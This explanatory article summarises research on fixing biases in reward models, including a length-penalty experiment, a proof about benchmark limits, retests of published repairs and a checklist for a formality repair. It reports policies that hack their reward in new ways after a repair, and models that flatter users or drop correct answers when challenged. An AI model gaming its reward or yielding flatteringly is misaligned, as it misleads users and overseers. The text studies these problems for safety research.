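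Length may be tied to flattery too, though the correlation depends on how researchers measure flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. But when the models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the person had no reliable link to the length of the reply.

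### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and trained it with GRPO. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a charge for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Lamparth and colleagues set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps. They then tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also output a probability that the answer was correct.

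| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed that damage.

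The policy's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at the highest setting. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other four.

The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest setting runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance, and answers were about as long as before training. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than that. A correction that only cancels a bonus may therefore do less harm than a stronger one.

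The explanation is also less certain than the result, because Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the penalized policies refused more questions. Flattery did not clearly increase. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies abandoned it 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as the penalty rose. The experiment used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

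### What a repair can do to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any unwanted feature other than the one the repair targets changed.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
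|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the length experiment at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy to measure true quality. Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the answers improve overall.

Overcorrection may happen because the repair is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. It may also happen because the feature carries useful information, as formal wording does in a tenant's letter, in which case even a weak repair does harm. A developer can distinguish the two causes by applying a quarter, half and three-quarters of the repair. If any of these gives better answers than no repair, the full version was too strong.

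The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the bias. A repair fitted to human judgements may succeed where one fitted to an AI judge's ratings fails, because people and AI judges respond differently to style.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench score reward models on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can reliably separate success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

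Their proof uses a reward model that gives one point per unit of three properties: the feature that the repair targets, a second unwanted feature, and true quality. The repair stops the reward for the first. Each property follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in the starting policy's answers. The repair then changes the trained policy's average for the other two properties by

change in average = −(correlation with the targeted feature) / beta

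The proof compares four starting policies that differ only in these correlations:

| Correlation of targeted feature with second feature | Correlation of targeted feature with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Falls | Falls | Harmful substitution |
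| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, repair and test answers, so their benchmark scores are identical. They differ only in their starting policies, which the benchmark does not measure.

In the row for harmful substitution, the second unwanted feature becomes less common. Most people would not call this substitution, but the definition counts a change in either direction. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 would make the feature more common without altering the rest of the row, so the proof also covers this more worrying case.

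The theorem rules out a guarantee, but benchmark scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the quality of the resulting policies (0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO). The proof also depends on the test answers not coming from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows beta can reweight them with the formula for the trained policy to estimate what training would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

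To tell the outcomes apart, it is enough to measure true quality and the other unwanted features on new answers from both trained policies, since these measurements define the outcomes. This is hard in practice because someone has to judge quality without relying on the reward model and decide which unwanted features to measure. Even a clean result does not cover features that nobody measured.

### Published repairs under this standard

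Lamparth and colleagues retested two published fixes for length bias on five reward models. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected one answer before the fix and one after it.

The first repair fits a curve to score and length across all prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. On prompts from AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the length-score correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had favored longer answers now favored shorter ones. The newly selected answers beat the original selections slightly less than half the time for two reward models, slightly more than half for two others, and about half for the fifth.

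The second repair, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, and worsened them for the fifth, with a win rate of 46.2%.

These effects are small, and the retest didn't measure other unwanted features, so it can't show whether one bias replaced another. It does show that a repair can look successful across a whole dataset and still make the selected answers worse. A formality repair could fail this way if legal questions get both more formal answers and higher scores than cooking questions. A curve fitted to all the answers would attribute the whole difference in scores to formality, and subtracting it would put the more formal of any two answers to the same question at a disadvantage.

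Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, including ODIN, RRM and the reweighting method based on susceptibilities. They found none with enough evidence to establish success, although most of the repairs may work well. In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest. Another 12 reported better answers but did not check a full set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. A few works tracked length or refusals, but none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

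### Other policies trained after a repair

*BiasReducer*, which is not in the survey, is the best counterexample to substitution. Liu and colleagues used it to train Qwen and Llama policies, which became both less wordy and less flattering without losing quality, so reducing one bias need not increase another. However, both features are among those the method targets. A stricter test would measure features it does not target.

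*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), by contrast, gives some evidence of substitution. The researchers collected the behaviors that a policy had exploited during training and built new comparisons in which answers with those behaviors were marked as worse. They trained a new reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy against it. The policy still hacked the reward, mostly in ways that had not appeared with the original reward model. Substitution would explain this result, but two training runs might also turn up different exploits by chance.

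A repair can also leave the original bias in place. Hahm and colleagues trained policies with PPO against three kinds of reward model designed to resist hacking, and the bias they studied became more common with all three. With one, it eventually appeared in every answer. With the other two, it peaked at 59% and 67%, but the quality of the answers improved much less. In this experiment, the biased answers were also better, so limiting the bias meant giving up some of the improvement. Repairing a formality bias would involve the same trade-off wherever formal answers are better on average.

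### A constructed example: formality and confidence

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reward model adds 0.176 points for formal wording (the earlier gap of 0.18 before rounding) and 0.10 points for sounding confident, and the answers are otherwise equal. Before training, 30% of the policy's answers are formal and 50% are confident. At a beta of 0.1, the formality bonus makes each formal answer 5.8 times as likely relative to a casual one, and the confidence bonus makes each confident answer 2.7 times as likely relative to one that isn't confident. A developer then removes only the formality bonus and trains again from the same starting model.

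The result depends on how formality and confidence are correlated at the start. In the first row of the table, 5% of answers are formal and confident, 25% formal and hedged, 45% casual and confident, and 25% casual and hedged. In the last row, the shares are 25%, 5%, 25% and 45%, in the same order.

| In the starting model | Formal answers, original → repaired reward | Confident answers, original → repaired reward |
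|---|---|---|
| Formal answers hedge more | 60% → 21% | 54% → 73% |
| The features are unrelated | 71% → 30% | 73% → 73% |
| Formal answers are more confident | 79% → 39% | 86% → 73% |

In the first row, the formality and confidence bonuses work against each other, because most of the formal answers are hedged. Removing the formality bonus lets the confidence bonus take full effect, so the policy becomes more confident even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. In the last row, removing the formality bonus makes the policy less confident.

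In all three cases, counterfactual pairs would reduce the reward gap for formality from 0.176 to zero and leave the gap for confidence at 0.10.

Whether the change in the first row is harmful depends on its effect on readers. If 30% of confident answers are wrong, the share of all answers that are both confident and wrong rises from 16% to 22%. A cook may still gain more from plainer wording than they lose from these errors, which would make the repair a contaminated success.

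Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Removing the formality bonus reduces that deviation, which can increase confidence even when formality and confidence are unrelated. In the middle row, the rescaled confidence bonus rises from about 1 to about 2, but only if the answers are nearly equal in content.

### Checks for a formality repair

The recommendations from Lamparth and colleagues, adapted to formality, suggest the following sequence:

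1. Before the repair, list the other features that might change. Length, confidence and flattery should be on the list, and jargon, politeness and formatting are sensible additions. Choose a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as checked facts or how well readers can follow the answer.
2. Label a sample of the starting model's answers to see which of these features go together with formality.
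3. Use counterfactual pairs to confirm that the reward gap for formality has shrunk for cooking tips and remains for letters to landlords. Compare answers to the same prompt rather than relying on a correlation across all prompts.
4. Compare the spread of scores before and after the repair. If all the scores have shrunk, the KL penalty has more influence, and the policy will change less for that reason alone.
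5. Train policies on the original and repaired rewards from the same starting model, with the same beta and several random seeds. Best-of-n is a cheaper first test.
6. Measure formality, quality and every listed feature on new answers from both sets of policies. The repair passes if unneeded formality falls, quality rises and the other features stay within the margin of error.
7. If quality doesn't rise, try weaker versions of the repair to find out whether it was too strong or removed something useful.
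8. Repeat the test with a starting model from another family, and refit the repair on preference data from different raters.
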